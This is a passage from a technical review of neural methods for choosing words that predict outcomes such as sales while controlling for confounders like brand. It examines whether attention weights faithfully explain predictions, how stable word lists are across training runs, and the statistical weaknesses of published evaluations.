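If words are scored by the gradient of the loss, every word gets a score of zero when the network predicts a listing's sales perfectly, and the signs are reversed when it predicts too little. Li, Chen and colleagues used this gradient in their saliency maps for sentiment, whereas *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) recommends using the gradient of the prediction. Scoring words by deleting them avoids the problem because it uses no gradients.

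### How much the list changes between runs

Training the same network again with a different random seed can produce a different list, because the seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the training texts. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained each of their networks with ten seeds and compared the words that mattered most in each text. On average, 40 to 60 percent of these words differed between seeds. They found similar instability whether they used attention, gradients or LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to altered versions of the text.

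Pretrained models have the same problem. *Explanation Sensitivity to the Randomness of Large Language Models* (Bogaert et al., 2024) found that models with similar accuracy could make the same prediction but have different explanations. For *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 models on each dataset, changing only the random seed. They measured stability by correlating each model's word scores for a text with the average scores from the other models.

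When one class of sentences always contained "John" and the other always contained "James", the word scores were almost identical across models. When a random word replaced "James", the correlation between models' scores for sentences without "John" fell to about 0.7. The models recognised these sentences by the absence of a word, but only words that are present can receive a score. Likewise, if poor sellers stand out mainly because their listings lack polite phrases, a list of words that predict low sales will not show this.

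Loncour and colleagues also found more stable scores for separating astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for separating news from opinion. They suggest that the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabularies. The wording that affects sales is probably closer to the news and opinion case, so an analyst should expect somewhat unstable scores.

These studies compared scores within individual texts. Combining scores from many texts into a lexicon should cancel some of the noise, but the choice of model and ranking rule can still matter a lot. Geng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 between word lists from models that ignored word order, while average correlations for models that used word order ranged from 0.11 to 0.63.

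In 2018, Pryzant and colleagues produced lexicons from 500 random splits of each dataset but did not report how much the lexicons overlapped. They printed words from randomly chosen lexicons and said the others had similar characteristics. Readers can't tell whether "ma'am", which ranked near the top for the complaints, appeared in nearly all the lexicons or only a few.

An analyst should train the network with at least ten seeds on the same split, then repeat this on several splits. Comparing the word lists across seeds shows how much they depend on chance in training, and comparing them across splits shows how much they also depend on which texts were in the training data. Two lists can be compared by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined. Two lists of 150 words that share 100 have 200 distinct words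 in total, so their overlap is 0.5. If the vocabulary has 10,000 words, two random lists of 150 would share about two.

The analyst should report the average overlap and the share of runs in which each selected word appears. Words with similar meanings may replace each other from run to run, so it helps to group them before judging a finding unstable. Madhyastha and Jain also made attention weights more consistent between seeds by averaging the network's parameters throughout training, though they did not test this with an adversary.

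High overlap between the word lists from different runs doesn't show that the confounder is gone, because a brand name could appear in every list. The analyst should also measure leakage in each run. If brand names appear only in the runs with high leakage, the adversarial training probably failed in those runs, and averaging their lists with the others would hide the failure.

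## Whether attention weights explain the prediction

An attention ranking may not show which words the predictions depended on, even if it stays the same from run to run and contains no brand names. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the prediction depended on, and plausible if people find it convincing. A list of sensible-looking phrases is evidence only that the explanation is plausible.

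Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained two versions of an LSTM with attention to predict how one party in a news sentence felt about another. They also trained the second version to put its attention on the words that annotators had marked as the reason for each label. Crowd workers compared the two versions' attention weights on the same sentences. They judged the second version's weights better 34.7 percent of the time and the first version's better 18.0 percent of the time, with the rest ties.

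To test faithfulness, the researchers masked each word in turn, found the one that lowered the network's confidence most, and checked where it ranked by attention. With the trained weights, it ranked about 17th on average, and the words above it held 68.8 percent of the attention. In a random ranking, they would hold about half. The weights that readers preferred were therefore a worse guide than chance to the most influential word.

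The same training worked well on a second collection of sentences, about who helps or harms whom. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", the trained weights emphasised "hurt". The most influential word moved from about 8th place to 2nd in sentences that the network labelled correctly. Annotators had marked fewer than two words per sentence in this collection and more than four in the other. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the longer marked passages included words the network didn't need.

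### The arithmetic behind the dispute

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that if the final predictor is linear, the prediction is a weighted average, just as e is:

Ŷ = Σᵢ aᵢ pᵢ, where pᵢ = w · hᵢ + b

Here w and b are the predictor's parameters, and pᵢ is what the network would predict if position i had all the attention. If every pᵢ is about the same, the attention weights hardly affect the prediction.

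The formula also gives the effect of removing one position. If the other weights grow in proportion so that they still add up to one, the prediction falls by

aᵢ (pᵢ − Ŷ) / (1 − aᵢ)

Suppose a three-word text has these values, so that predicted log sales are 3.1.

| Position | Attention weight | pᵢ | Change in prediction if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "staff" | 0.6 | 3.0 | +0.15 |
| "recommends" | 0.3 | 3.5 | −0.17 |
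| "this" | 0.1 | 2.5 | +0.07 |

The position with the highest weight lowers predicted sales, and "recommends" has a slightly larger effect with half the weight.

### Correlation, shuffling and alternative weights

Jain and Wallace trained bidirectional LSTMs with attention on film reviews, news articles, hospital records and other texts. They argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

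They first ranked the words in each text by attention and by gradient, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDB film reviews, τ averaged 0.37, meaning a little over two thirds of pairs were in the same order. Comparing attention with deletion gave about 0.30. On posts about baseball and hockey, comparing attention with gradients gave averages of only 0.08 and 0.13. But replacing the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately raised the average for film reviews to about 0.65.

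A low τ doesn't show which ranking is wrong, since gradients and deletion also have faults. τ can also be low because long texts contain many irrelevant words whose order is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should also affect the comparison between gradients and deletion, yet those measures generally agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. They concede that attention might still agree well with them on the few most important words, which are the ones that matter for a lexicon.

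Next they shuffled the attention weights in each text 100 times, leaving the hidden states unchanged. One negative review contained the words "what a waste of time". The network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive and placed a high weight on "waste". Shuffling the weights typically changed this probability by only 0.006.

They also searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and still gave a probability of 0.01. They found nearly opposite weights for many other texts. Hospital records that the network classed as showing diabetes were an exception, because a few words identify the disease and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

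Both experiments show that the network could make those predictions without those particular weights, but not that the word "waste" was unimportant. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, but the LSTM may have copied information about "waste" into the hidden state at "was". The network would then depend on "waste" under either set of weights.

Shuffling the attention weights can also hurt overall performance. When Tutek and Šnajder did this to a similar network, its F1 score fell by 13.4 points on IMDB and by 5.0 points on single sentences from film reviews.

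### Removing heavily weighted items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest, as in the table above. Some of their networks applied attention to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. On questions from Yahoo Answers, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted topic 9.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent for a random sentence. So the highest weight is related to importance, but in about nine texts out of ten the network made the same decision without that sentence. One reason is that several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify its topic.

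Because different items can carry the same information, they removed items one after another, in ranked order, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often did slightly better than ranking by the gradient alone.

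The formula for removal suggests that this is because the effect of removing a position depends on both aᵢ and pᵢ, while the attention weight is only aᵢ. With a linear predictor, the gradient with respect to aᵢ is w · hᵢ, which equals pᵢ apart from the constant b.

Decisions changed much sooner when the encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours than when it was recurrent, and sooner still with no encoder. In the networks without an encoder, attention was generally as good as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words over many positions.

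The test removes hidden states, so it can't show what would happen if the words were missing. It also counts only changed decisions, so an analyst who predicts a number such as sales would have to choose how large a change counts, such as 10 percent.

### What counts as a fair alternative

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's correlation results but object to how they chose the alternative weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, without using those parameters, so they didn't show that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second doesn't refute the first.

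They proposed four tests of their own. One trains the network with equal weights at every position to see whether it needs attention. Another gives the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, they should help the simpler network too. The table gives F1 scores.

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDB |
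|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word, deliberately different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

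Attention added less than a point on the film-review sentences and on two sets of news texts not shown here. If a network performs equally well without attention, shuffling its attention weights is a poor test of whether attention can explain anything. But a network trained with attention may still depend on its weights, even if one trained with equal weights performs well. Training with equal weights lowered performance on IMDB by 2.3 points, but when Tutek and Šnajder imposed equal weights on a network that had already learned its own, the F1 score fell by 10.0.

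For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the LSTM with eight random seeds to see how much attention varies by chance. The weights hardly changed on the film-review sentences but varied a lot on records of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less surprising.

The fourth test answers their own objection by training a complete network to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. Its loss for each text was

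difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

One such network reached an F1 score of 0.905 on IMDB, and its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average. The divergence between the two sets of attention weights was 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.693. This supports Jain and Wallace, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found that choosing weights separately for each text had exaggerated how easy the weights are to change.

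The last row of the table gives the word-by-word network's results with these deliberately different weights. These weights did far worse than the original weights on three of the four datasets, and worse than equal weights on both film-review datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary training gives attention weights some real meaning.

The ordinary weights seem to favour words that are informative on their own, but the test doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words. The deliberately different weights might be faithful to their own network, if that network gathers information about the whole review at a position such as "was". A word-by-word network couldn't use information stored there. Passing the test also doesn't rule out confounding, because weights that favour "Daison" would help a simpler network predict sales.

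Tutek and Šnajder also doubted the fourth test. A network that learns to copy another's predictions also copies its mistakes, which may push it towards the same patterns and similar attention. Unless we know which words are good reasons for the label, a large difference in attention could mean either a misleading explanation or a second valid one.

### Tying attention to the words

The encoder causes much of this problem by mixing information from different words into each hidden state. Tutek and Šnajder calculated the prediction from each hidden state alone, as in pᵢ above, for texts that the network classified correctly. For news articles, the average probability from a single position was 0.887. Most positions could therefore support a confident prediction, whatever word was there.

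They tried several ways to keep each hidden state close to its own word. One adds a penalty to the training loss:

(δ / n) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the word vector at position i, n is the number of words, and δ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the average probability from a single position fell to 0.615 for news articles. On the film-review sentences, shuffling the weights lowered the F1 score by 18.0 points instead of 5.0, while the score with the learned weights fell only from 84.2 to 83.5.

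The weights therefore affect the prediction more, and each one corresponds more closely to a single word. Both changes should help the weights explain the prediction, but neither is direct evidence that the highest weights fall on the words the prediction depends on. Tutek and Šnajder call their methods "by no means" foolproof, and the benefit often shrank when they added more LSTM layers.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, instead gave every word in the vocabulary a learned score, s(xᵢ), that doesn't depend on context:

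e = Σᵢ aᵢ s(xᵢ) hᵢ

They deleted words from the text, which is a stricter test than setting attention weights to zero. The table gives their LSTM results for the simplest version of the score, averaged over five datasets and two kinds of attention.

| Ranking | Decision changes after deleting the top word, before and after adding word scores | Share of words deleted before the decision changes, before and after |
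|---|---|---|
| Attention | 6.2%, 4.8% | 56%, 48% |
| Attention × gradient | 8.3%, 12.8% | 44%, 20% |

The word scores did little to improve explanations based on attention alone, and they made attention worse at identifying the single most important word. This makes sense because s(xᵢ) affects how much a position contributes to e but isn't part of aᵢ, although the gradient with respect to aᵢ does include it.

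Some of the improvement may also come from the networks changing their decisions more easily. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that after they added the scores, rankings that don't use attention usually needed fewer deletions too.

### Words that count against the prediction

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often attention weights mislead because they are never negative. They removed the item with the highest weight and checked whether the network's confidence in its prediction rose. If it did, the item had been counting against the prediction.

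This happened for 31 percent of Yelp reviews and 28 percent of news articles. Multiplying attention by its gradient, which can be negative, gave the wrong direction in only 2 and 3 percent of cases. Using only the gradient's sign gave the wrong direction in 16 and 18 percent, so the gradient's size also matters.

Attention can make such an error and still pick an important word. In a review that praises the service and calls the food garbage, both parts affect the prediction. But a seller's list of high-attention words could include some that put customers off. The test also covers only the top item in each text, so a method can pass it and still rank the other items badly.

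### After adversarial training

Adversarial training can remove the confounders from e without moving attention to words unrelated to them. Pryzant and colleagues had hoped attention would move this way, but the adversary receives only the weighted average, which can be independent of the brand even when its individual terms are not.

Suppose two brands are equally polite, but the premium brand's house style makes the encoder overestimate politeness by 1. Let q be a listing's true politeness. The encoder has one hidden state for the brand name and one for the rest of the text, each with a weight of 0.5.

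| Brand | Hidden state at the name | Hidden state for the rest | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | −1 | q + 1 | q/2 |
| Cheap | 0 | q | q/2 |

No attacker can recover the brand from e, yet half of the attention is on the brand name. The attention is faithful, because the network uses the name to correct for the house style. Without the name, the network would overestimate the politeness of every premium listing. The name still doesn't belong in the lexicon, since adding it to another seller's description would not make it more polite.

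Low attention on a brand name is equally weak evidence that the network ignores it. Other hidden states can contain the name, and Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that a network can give a word little attention and still use it. The penalty that Tutek and Šnajder proposed might help. If the hidden state at "Daison" has to stay close to the word's vector, the network has few ways to hide the brand other than lowering the attention weight there. However, they did not test the penalty with an adversary, and training could also change the word vector.

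*Topics to Avoid* shows how much the choice of ranking can matter. Kumar and colleagues ranked words from their native-language classifiers twice, once by average attention and once by saliency, which they computed from the gradient of the predicted language's probability. These are some of the highest-ranked words in the Reddit data.

| Training | By attention | By saliency |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | Sweden, France, Greece, Finland, Poland | Poland, Greek, Romania, Greece, France |
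| Alternating adversarial training | the, in, to, of, that, a | the, of, to, I, a, in, Greece, Romania, France, Finland |

After adversarial training, the saliency list still included "Greece", "Romania", "France" and "Finland", with "French" and "Finnish" further down. The attention list from the same network contained only function words, such as articles and prepositions, and a few symbols. Learners of English often misuse function words, so judging by the attention list alone, the training appears to have worked.

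The saliency list may be wrong, since a word's gradient can differ from the effect of deleting the word and the list comes from only one trained network. Kumar and colleagues did not test this by deleting the country names one at a time. Their masking experiment is consistent with the list, because masking topical words still lowered this network's accuracy. But it masked many words at once, so it can't show whether the four country names were responsible.

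The attention list is no concern if the network has learned how writers use "the" and "in", but it is worrying if the hidden state at "in" contains the country mentioned next to it. Attention weights can't show which is true.

### Attention in transformers

The networks in the 2019 dispute had one set of attention weights for each text. A transformer has many layers, each with several attention heads, and each head computes weights between pairs of positions. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which compute about 2.9 million weights for a description of 200 tokens. An analyst who wants one number per word has to choose heads or average over them, and different choices can rank the words differently.

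Adding a single attention layer on top of a transformer avoids having to choose among the transformer's own attention layers and heads, but the vectors it weights still mix information from several words. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested this setup with BERT. When they deleted words in order of attention weight, they had to remove 59 percent of them on average before the model's decision changed, slightly more than for the LSTM.

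It is also less clear what a position represents in deeper layers. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) wanted to use attention to study how language models relate words such as "Labradoodle" and "dog". They found that by the middle layers, the vector at each position was much less similar to the vector of the word originally there. When they shuffled the word vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, the resulting attention diagrams still looked linguistically sensible.

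People could find structure even in the attention diagrams of a disrupted network, which is a good reason not to trust plausibility. The drop in similarity is weaker evidence that a position no longer represents its word. If a layer rotated every vector by 90 degrees, the similarity would fall to zero, but each vector would still identify its word. Abdelhalim and colleagues would need to show that a classifier can't recover the word from the vector.

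Transformers also give a lot of attention to tokens with little meaning, especially the first token in a text. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found this by accident while measuring how attention falls with distance. In a Llama model with about 1.2 billion parameters, average attention to the token 100 places back was 3.7 times the attention to the token five places back, because the token 100 places back was sometimes the first one in the text. They left the 100-token distance out of their analysis.

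Their main experiment tested whether attention to function words and punctuation affects the output. They added a constant δ to the score of each such token before the softmax:

aⱼ ∝ exp(sⱼ + δ)

With δ = 2, average attention to these tokens five places back rose by 16 to 24 percent. The change had no effect on GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model. It seemed to harm a larger Llama model, and its mixed effects on OPT, another open model, roughly cancelled out. But other experiments by Dangal and Shakya suggested that function tokens matter. For example, inserting commas at clause boundaries improved some predictions. They conclude that these tokens contribute more through the information in their hidden states than through the amount of attention they receive.

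That fits the worrying reading of Kumar and colleagues' list, in which "in" matters because of the information stored at its position. But the experiment raised attention only moderately and never lowered it, so it doesn't show that lowering attention would be harmless. The models were also small, with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and they predicted words rather than classifying texts. The two Llama models were each tested with only two random seeds.

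In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) defend attention as an explanation of transformers' predictions. They argue that the formal case against it contains errors, and they calculate "efficient attention", which keeps only the components of the weights that have an effect. For example, if two positions have identical vectors, moving weight from one to the other leaves the weighted average unchanged, so only their combined weight matters. In experiments on four datasets, they found that efficient attention played a causal role in predictions that required context. This result supports using the adjusted weights rather than the raw weights that analysts usually plot, although the adjusted weights still apply to positions rather than single words.

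Multiplying attention by its gradient helps less in transformers than in simpler networks. Liu and colleagues found that it gave the wrong direction more often in transformers. Adding layers to simpler networks also made nearly every explanation method they tested give the wrong direction more often.

### Checks before presenting an attention ranking

1. Train the same network with equal attention weights. If it predicts held-out sales just as well, attention isn't needed for the task, and there is little reason to use it as an explanation.

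2. Delete the highest-ranked words from the descriptions and run the whole network again. Setting their attention weights to zero isn't enough, because other hidden states may contain the same information.

3. Compare the change in predicted sales with the change after deleting equally many random words of similar frequency. Then compare it with the change after deleting the words ranked highest by attention multiplied by its gradient. If attention does no better than random words, discard the ranking. If the product does clearly better than attention, use the product.

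4. Record whether deleting each selected word raises or lowers predicted sales, and list the two groups separately.

5. When replacing brand names to test whether the network relies on them, include names with low attention that don't appear in the lexicon.

6. For a transformer, choose the layers and heads before looking at the words, and report how much the list changes under other reasonable choices.

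7. If people rate the list, report their ratings as evidence of plausibility only.

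## Testing the selected words on held-out data

The checks on attention weights show whether a word ranking reflects how the network makes its predictions. A seller also needs to know whether the selected words predict sales in listings that were not used to choose them, and whether they improve a prediction based on brand and price.

### Measuring improvement and association

In 2018, Pryzant and colleagues estimated the informativeness coefficient, I(L), as follows:

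1. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the confounders alone.
2. Select a lexicon.
3. Fit a second regression on the confounders and the lexicon words together.
4. Measure both regressions' errors on test texts, and subtract the second error from the first.

The errors must be measured on test texts because adding useless words to a regression never raises the error on the texts used to fit it, but usually raises the error on new texts. The estimate can therefore be negative, although I(L) can't.

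Small test sets give noisy estimates. In the earlier worked example, using the polite phrase as a predictor along with the brand lowered the squared error from 0.16 to 0.15. The improvement varies between listings with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the standard error of the average improvement is about 0.008 with 100 test listings and 0.0025 with 1,000. An analyst with 100 listings could easily miss the phrase's effect.

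Pryzant and colleagues also measured how strongly each selected word was associated with each confounder. For a categorical confounder such as brand, they used Cramér's V:

V = √[ χ² / (n × m) ]

Here n is the number of texts, and χ² measures how far the counts of texts with and without the word in each category differ from the counts expected if word and category were unrelated. m is one less than the smaller of the number of categories and the number of values the word variable can take. A word is either present or absent, so m is 1. V ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. If "luxury" appears in 90 percent of a premium brand's listings and 10 percent of a cheap brand's, and the two brands have the same number of listings, V is 0.8. For a continuous confounder such as price, they used the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between price and a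 variable that is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it isn't.

V can be high by chance when there are many categories. For a word unrelated to K brands, χ² averages about K − 1, so V is around √[(K − 1)/n]. With 200 brands and 1,000 listings, this is 0.45. The analyst should therefore shuffle the brand labels, recalculate V, and report how far the real figure exceeds the shuffled one. Training a classifier to predict the brand from all the lexicon words at once also helps, because words that are weak predictors individually may identify a brand in combination.

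### Rakuten in 2017

In the first study, Pryzant and colleagues selected 500 features with each method and tested them on the 2,131 items they had labelled by product. They used a mixed-effects regression, which gives each word a fixed coefficient and treats the effects of brands and products as random draws from normal distributions. If σ_f² is the variance of the part of the prediction that comes from the text, σ_b² and σ_p² are the variances of the brand and product effects, and σ_ε² is the remaining variance, then

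marginal R² = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_b² + σ_p² + σ_ε²)

conditional R² = (σ_f² + σ_b² + σ_p²) / (σ_f² + σ_b² + σ_p² + σ_ε²)

Marginal R² covers the text alone, and conditional R² covers text, brand and product together. The table gives conditional R² for features made of subword units, which are frequent word fragments.

| Features in the regression | Chocolate | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and product only | 0.57 | 0.44 |
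| Adding lasso features | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Adding mutual information features | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Adding odds ratio features | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Adding network features, no gradient reversal | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Adding network features, gradient reversal | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Without gradient reversal, the network's features did slightly worse than the lasso's in both categories. Gradient reversal also helped when the features were whole words, raising R² from 0.75 to 0.81 for chocolate and from 0.69 to 0.75 for health products.

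Pryzant and colleagues fitted the regression to the test items, because only those had product identities, and calculated R² on the same items. These figures therefore don't measure prediction on new listings. An ordinary regression on 500 random features would explain, on average, 54 percent (500/923) of the variance in 924 chocolate items and 41 percent in 1,207 health items. The network's marginal R² was 0.60 for chocolate and 0.44 for health.

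The comparison is rough because mixed-effects software estimates variances differently. With the software's default settings, random features would give a marginal R² closer to 0.35 for chocolate and 0.29 for health. Even so, much of the reported R² could be due to overfitting.

Overfitting probably favoured the network over the other methods. Pryzant and colleagues collected attention weights by running the network on the test items, so every feature it selected appears there. The other methods selected features from the training data, and some of those may never appear in the test items. With 500 random features, the share of variance in chocolate sales explained would fall from 54 percent to 43 percent if 100 of them were missing. The comparison between the network with and without gradient reversal is fairer, since both versions selected features from the test items, but there is no measure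 of how much R² would vary with a different random seed.

The regression also leaves out price, so "bargain" could still improve the fit just by indicating a low price. Pryzant and colleagues explain that price couldn't be a random effect because it is continuous, but they could have included it as a fixed effect, like the words.

They measured association with the confounders separately. The network's features had an average V of 0.42 with brand, compared with 0.54 to 0.58 for the other methods, and 0.38 with product, compared with 0.55 to 0.57. Adversarial training made little difference to the correlation with price, which averaged 0.07 for the network's features and 0.08 for every other method.

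It is hard to tell how much association with brand remained, because Pryzant and colleagues don't say which data the 0.42 came from. If it came from the test items, which have 201 chocolate vendors and 384 health vendors, words unrelated to brand would have a V of about 0.47 for chocolate and 0.56 for health. If it came from the full data, such words would have a V of about 0.2, and 0.42 would be a substantial association.

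"Predicting Sales from the Language of Product Descriptions" used t-tests on the regression coefficients to find the most influential words, then grouped them into informative wording such as "family size", appeals to authority such as "staff" and "doctor", seasonal words such as "Christmas", and polite language. If all 500 features were unrelated to sales, about 25 would still pass a test at the 5 percent level. The data also all come from December 2012, so even a properly held-out set drawn from them couldn't show which words help sell chocolate at other times of year, such as June.

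### Complaints, courses and health products

In the 2018 lexicon study, Pryzant and colleagues measured errors on held-out texts. They compared two versions of Deep Residualization and two of the Adversarial Selector with eight older methods. They trained every method on 500 random splits of each dataset and counted how often each method's 150-word lexicon improved the prediction most. Lexicons of 50, 250 and 500 words gave similar results.

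The new methods generally did best, but no single version was best on every dataset. For complaints, the word-count form of Deep Residualization had the best ratio of predictive improvement to association with the confounders. For course descriptions, the attention form of the Adversarial Selector did best, while residualizing regression and a single regression on words and confounders both beat Deep Residualization. For health products, the new methods again combined the largest improvements with the lowest association. An analyst with a new dataset would have to try several methods and compare them on held-out texts.

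Pryzant and colleagues chose each method's settings by how well its lexicons performed on 2,000 examples. This is sensible because the settings that predict sales best may not produce the best word list. But a wide search also picks settings that did well on those examples by chance, and neural networks have more settings to search than a log-odds ratio. A fair comparison would try a similar number of settings for each method. The 2,000 examples should also be excluded from the final tests, and Pryzant and colleagues don't report whether they were.

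Counting wins exaggerates the evidence because the 500 splits reuse the same texts. If 80 percent of texts go into training, any two training sets share about 80 percent of their texts. A method that suits this sample can win hundreds of times without being better on new data. Counting wins also treats a tiny margin the same as a large one.

It would be better to report the average difference in error with a standard error that accounts for the overlap between splits. If J tests are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of one result times 1/J. A common correction for overlap replaces 1/J with 1/J + n_test/n_train. For 500 splits with 80 percent of the texts in training, this raises the factor from 0.002 to 0.252 and makes the standard error about 11 times as large.

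The errors from the confounders alone are also surprisingly high. For complaints, the cross-entropy was 1.06, which is worse than giving both outcomes a probability of 50 percent (0.69 with natural logarithms, or 1 with base 2). For health products, the mean squared error in log sales was 116, so a typical prediction would be wrong by about 10.8, or a factor of about 48,000 in sales if the logarithms are natural. Unless the figures are on a scale the paper doesn't explain, the first regressions fitted very badly, and some words may have scored well by making up for the poor fit.

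The word lists also suggest that some confounding remained. For courses, the best method's top ten words included "eating", "sexual" and "culture". Pryzant and colleagues interpret these as appeals to students' interests, but they could just as well be the topics of popular courses, since courses with the same recorded subject can differ in content. The data cover six years, so random splits probably put the same course in both the training and test sets. A word that identifies one popular course would then pass the test on every split. Putting all years of a course in the same set would prevent this.

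Similarly, the list for health products included polite prefixes, which any seller can use, but also "protein", "soy" and "tablet". The data didn't record product categories, but Pryzant and colleagues suggest that controlling for the seller may partly control for category too, because sellers tend to specialise.

### Search advertisements

Pryzant and colleagues compared the attention-based Adversarial Selector with two newer methods, the Convolutional Adversarial Selector and the Directed Residualization Selector, on about 118,000 search advertisements for clothing, jobs and real estate. The ads were paired by landing page, with one ad in each pair in the 97.5th percentile for click rate and the other in the 2.5th.

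The table gives I(L) for lists of 50 single words associated with high click rates. The last column gives the share of selected words and phrases that contained a fashion retailer's name.

| Method | Clothing | Jobs | Real estate | Naming a retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed Residualization Selector | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.032 | 6.5% |
| Convolutional Adversarial Selector | 0.119 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 8.5% |
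| Adversarial Selector, attention | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 9% |
| Regression on words | 0.083 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 23% |
| Regression on words and confounders | 0.099 | 0.071 | 0.005 | 19% |
| Residualizing regression | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 13% |

The attention-based method avoided retailers' names almost as well as the newer methods, but the words it selected for clothing were far less informative. Its other results were mixed. For jobs, it beat the convolutional method on single words and tied for the best score on phrases associated with high click rates. Plain regression scored highest on real estate phrases associated with low click rates.

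Pryzant and colleagues suggest that unstable adversarial training or the complex relationship between attention and predictions may have hurt the attention-based method. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the newer methods changed both the encoder and the ranking rule. A cleaner test would be to train one network, rank its words by attention, by attention multiplied by its gradient, and by the effect of deleting each word, and then compare the three lists on the same test ads.

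The researchers also tested each new method without the part that controls for brand. Turning off gradient reversal lowered the convolutional method's I(L) by 0.24 on average, and removing Directed Residualization's initial prediction, which is based on the confounders, lowered its I(L) by 0.21. Both drops were statistically significant. The paper multiplies most of its I(L) scores by ten for readability, and presumably does so here, since the convolutional method never scored as high as 0.24 on the original scale. If so, the drops were 0.024 and 0.021 on that scale, compared with an average score of 0.056 for the convolutional method's lists of single words.

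These gains may not have come from removing confounding. The pairing gives every landing page as many successful ads as unsuccessful ones, so brand can't predict which group an ad belongs to. If a retailer's name was more common in successful ads, that was probably because ads with the name did better than ads for the same page without it. Competitors still can't use the name, so leaving it out makes the list more practical. Gradient reversal may have helped by favouring words that work across many brands.

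When data are paired, both ads in a pair should go into the same set, either training or test. If the successful ad is in the training set and its partner is in the test set, a regression may learn to associate their shared landing page with success and then predict the partner wrongly. This makes the regression on confounders look worse than it should, so adding words can improve its predictions more.

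### Peer reviews

*What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?*, by a different group of researchers, looks for words in peer reviews that predict whether a reviewer recommends acceptance, regardless of the paper's subject. It uses about 1,300 reviews of 427 papers submitted in 2017 to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The data didn't include the papers' subjects, so the researchers used each abstract as a proxy and turned it into a vector with SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers.

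They extended Deep Residualization to accept this vector as the confounder, then compared its 50-word lexicons with those from networks that didn't receive the abstract.

| Encoder and ranking rule | I(L) without the abstract | I(L) with Deep Residualization |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, attention | 0.025 | 0.091 |
| SciBERT, LIME | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| Word counts, weights | 0.004 | 0.013 |

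For the recurrent network, the new lexicon alone was slightly worse at predicting recommendations, with an F1 score of 0.59 instead of 0.60. But combined with the abstract, it raised the score from 0.60 to 0.64. This result would be expected if words that repeat information about the subject were replaced with words that add to it.

Technical words such as "variational" and "gan" disappeared from the top 50. The researchers conclude that technical terms had gone, but "adagrad", a method for training neural networks, remained. "Novelty", "carefully" and "convince" stayed on the list, and words such as "consistently" and "sufficiently" joined it. The researchers take these words as evidence that originality and soundness lead reviewers to recommend acceptance.

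The study supports residualization on a new kind of text, but the evidence is limited because the test set had only 38 papers and the researchers selected words from explanations of predictions on that same set. The causal claim also differs from the one in the seller's case. A reviewer writes "unconvincing" after forming an opinion of the paper, so changing the word in the review wouldn't change the opinion.

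### Why selection and testing need separate texts

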